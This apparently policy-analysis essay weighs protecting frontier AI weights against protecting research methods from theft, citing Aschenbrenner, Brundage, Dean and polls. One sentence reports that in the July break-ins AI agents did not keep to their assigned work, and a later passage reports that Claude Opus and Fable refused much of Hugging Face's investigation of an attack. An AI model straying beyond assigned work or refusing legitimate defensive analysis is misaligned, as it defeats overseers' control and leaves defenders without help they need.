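Aschenbrenner argued that working at 90 percent speed and keeping a lead is better than working at full speed and losing everything to theft. That is true if theft is nearly certain without extra security and the security works. In less extreme cases, whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much the security reduces the chance of theft.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is six months ahead of a rival and has a 50 percent chance of losing the entire lead to theft in the next year. Its expected lead is three months. If security slows its research by 10 percent for that year, the lead shrinks to 4.8 months, and the chance of theft must fall to 37.5 percent to keep the expected lead at three months (4.8 × 0.625 = 3). If security slowed research by half, a figure Brundage uses to describe an intolerable slowdown, the six-month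 lead would disappear within the year without any theft.

A 10 percent slowdown could therefore be worthwhile even if the security is far from perfect. But if only one company slows down, its less careful competitors benefit, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged. Brundage adds that researchers annoyed by strict rules can join a competitor. He also notes that frontier AI companies depend on many people who aren't American citizens, so requiring a security clearance for everyone would be impractical.

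Weights can be protected with software that blocks copying, which gets in researchers' way much less than compartments do. Automation could make compartments less disruptive. Dean expected about 2,000 people at the leading American developer to have broad access to recent methods in December 2026, and only 100 a year later, partly because AI would do more of the research. If he is right, methods would become easier to protect in the research stage, just as they become more valuable. But the AI agents that replace those people would also need access to the methods, and the July break-ins show that a company can't assume agents will keep to their assigned work.

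### Whether protection can work at all

Brundage compares weights to the private keys behind secure websites, which owners routinely protect even though they would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The comparison is encouraging because billions of people use the system without touching a key. But a key is small enough for specialized hardware to guard, while a frontier model's weights have to be in the memory of many chips whenever it runs. Brundage recognizes this problem and wants more investment in confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while chips process it. He reports that it doesn't yet work at the scale of the largest models.

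Some people doubt that companies will adopt strong enough measures. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, considers RAND's advice good policy but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. Participants in a January 2026 workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or startup. In the workshop poll that Dean cites, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030, and 17 thought no company would reach level 5 without legal pressure and government help. These are opinions from small groups, but they are consistent with the Financial Times report.

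Limits on outgoing data will become less effective if models get smaller. Dean forecast that the largest models would grow to 10 terabytes in April 2027 and shrink to 5 by the end of that year. An intruder might also train a smaller model inside the company's network and take that instead of the full file, though the company might notice the chips being used for this.

Methods are much harder to contain than weights. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights and calls the difference about a millionfold. It is actually two billionfold, which strengthens his point. According to the indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding got around Google's monitoring by pasting text into Apple Notes and saving it as PDF files.

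Aschenbrenner was more hopeful because only dozens of people may need the details of a particular breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour. But these firms can often pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for months, and such restrictions are generally unenforceable in California, where many AI developers are based.

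Aschenbrenner's best historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi's measurement showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, which Fermi reluctantly kept secret in 1940. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project. The case shows that guarding one small fact can matter a great deal, but it also depended on a German mistake, and an AI developer that makes a similar mistake can often correct it by running another experiment.

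Small groups can still contain spies. In a poll of about ten people, the average estimate was a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, that risk is about 0.36 percent, and halving the group to 100 would reduce the overall chance to 30 percent. Dean's forecast that the last compromised employee would lose access in a group of 100 is plausible but not certain.

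On present evidence, Brundage's order seems right for the most expensive security, because money spent protecting weights is more likely to stop a capable thief, and weights are the more dangerous artifact at the harm stage. Aschenbrenner's order seems right for basic measures such as need-to-know access and careful exit procedures, which cost little and could have stopped several of the known thefts.

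### When methods should be shared

All of this assumes that keeping methods secret benefits others besides the company that found them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on that. They note that a technique for better medical reasoning has very different effects from one that helps people build weapons, and that the value of spreading general improvements is highly contested.

Peter Jordan argues that strong security could make matters worse. If anyone could steal any model, companies and states would have little reason to spend heavily on building one. But if theft were impossible, whoever reached human-level AI first might dominate everyone else, which would intensify the race. These extremes leave out a lot, including that developers can catch up without stealing and that easy theft would give dangerous models to people who couldn't have built them. His argument is more persuasive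 for methods with broad civilian uses than for the weights of a model that can attack power grids.

Openness can also help defenders. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Hugging Face tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to investigate the July break-in, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing the attack as dangerous. An open model without those restrictions can help in such an emergency, although it can also help attackers.

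Publishing a method generally helps a small criminal group less than publishing weights does, because the group can't afford the training. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods for improving a finished model need so little computing power that a few people could use them to make a free model much more capable. Before publishing a method, a developer should therefore consider how much computing power it requires as well as how much it improves the model. A pretraining technique that requires a lot of computing power and that competitors will rediscover within weeks is a good candidate for publication, but a method that makes any free model better at hacking with little computing power is a bad one, even if it can be described in a single sentence.
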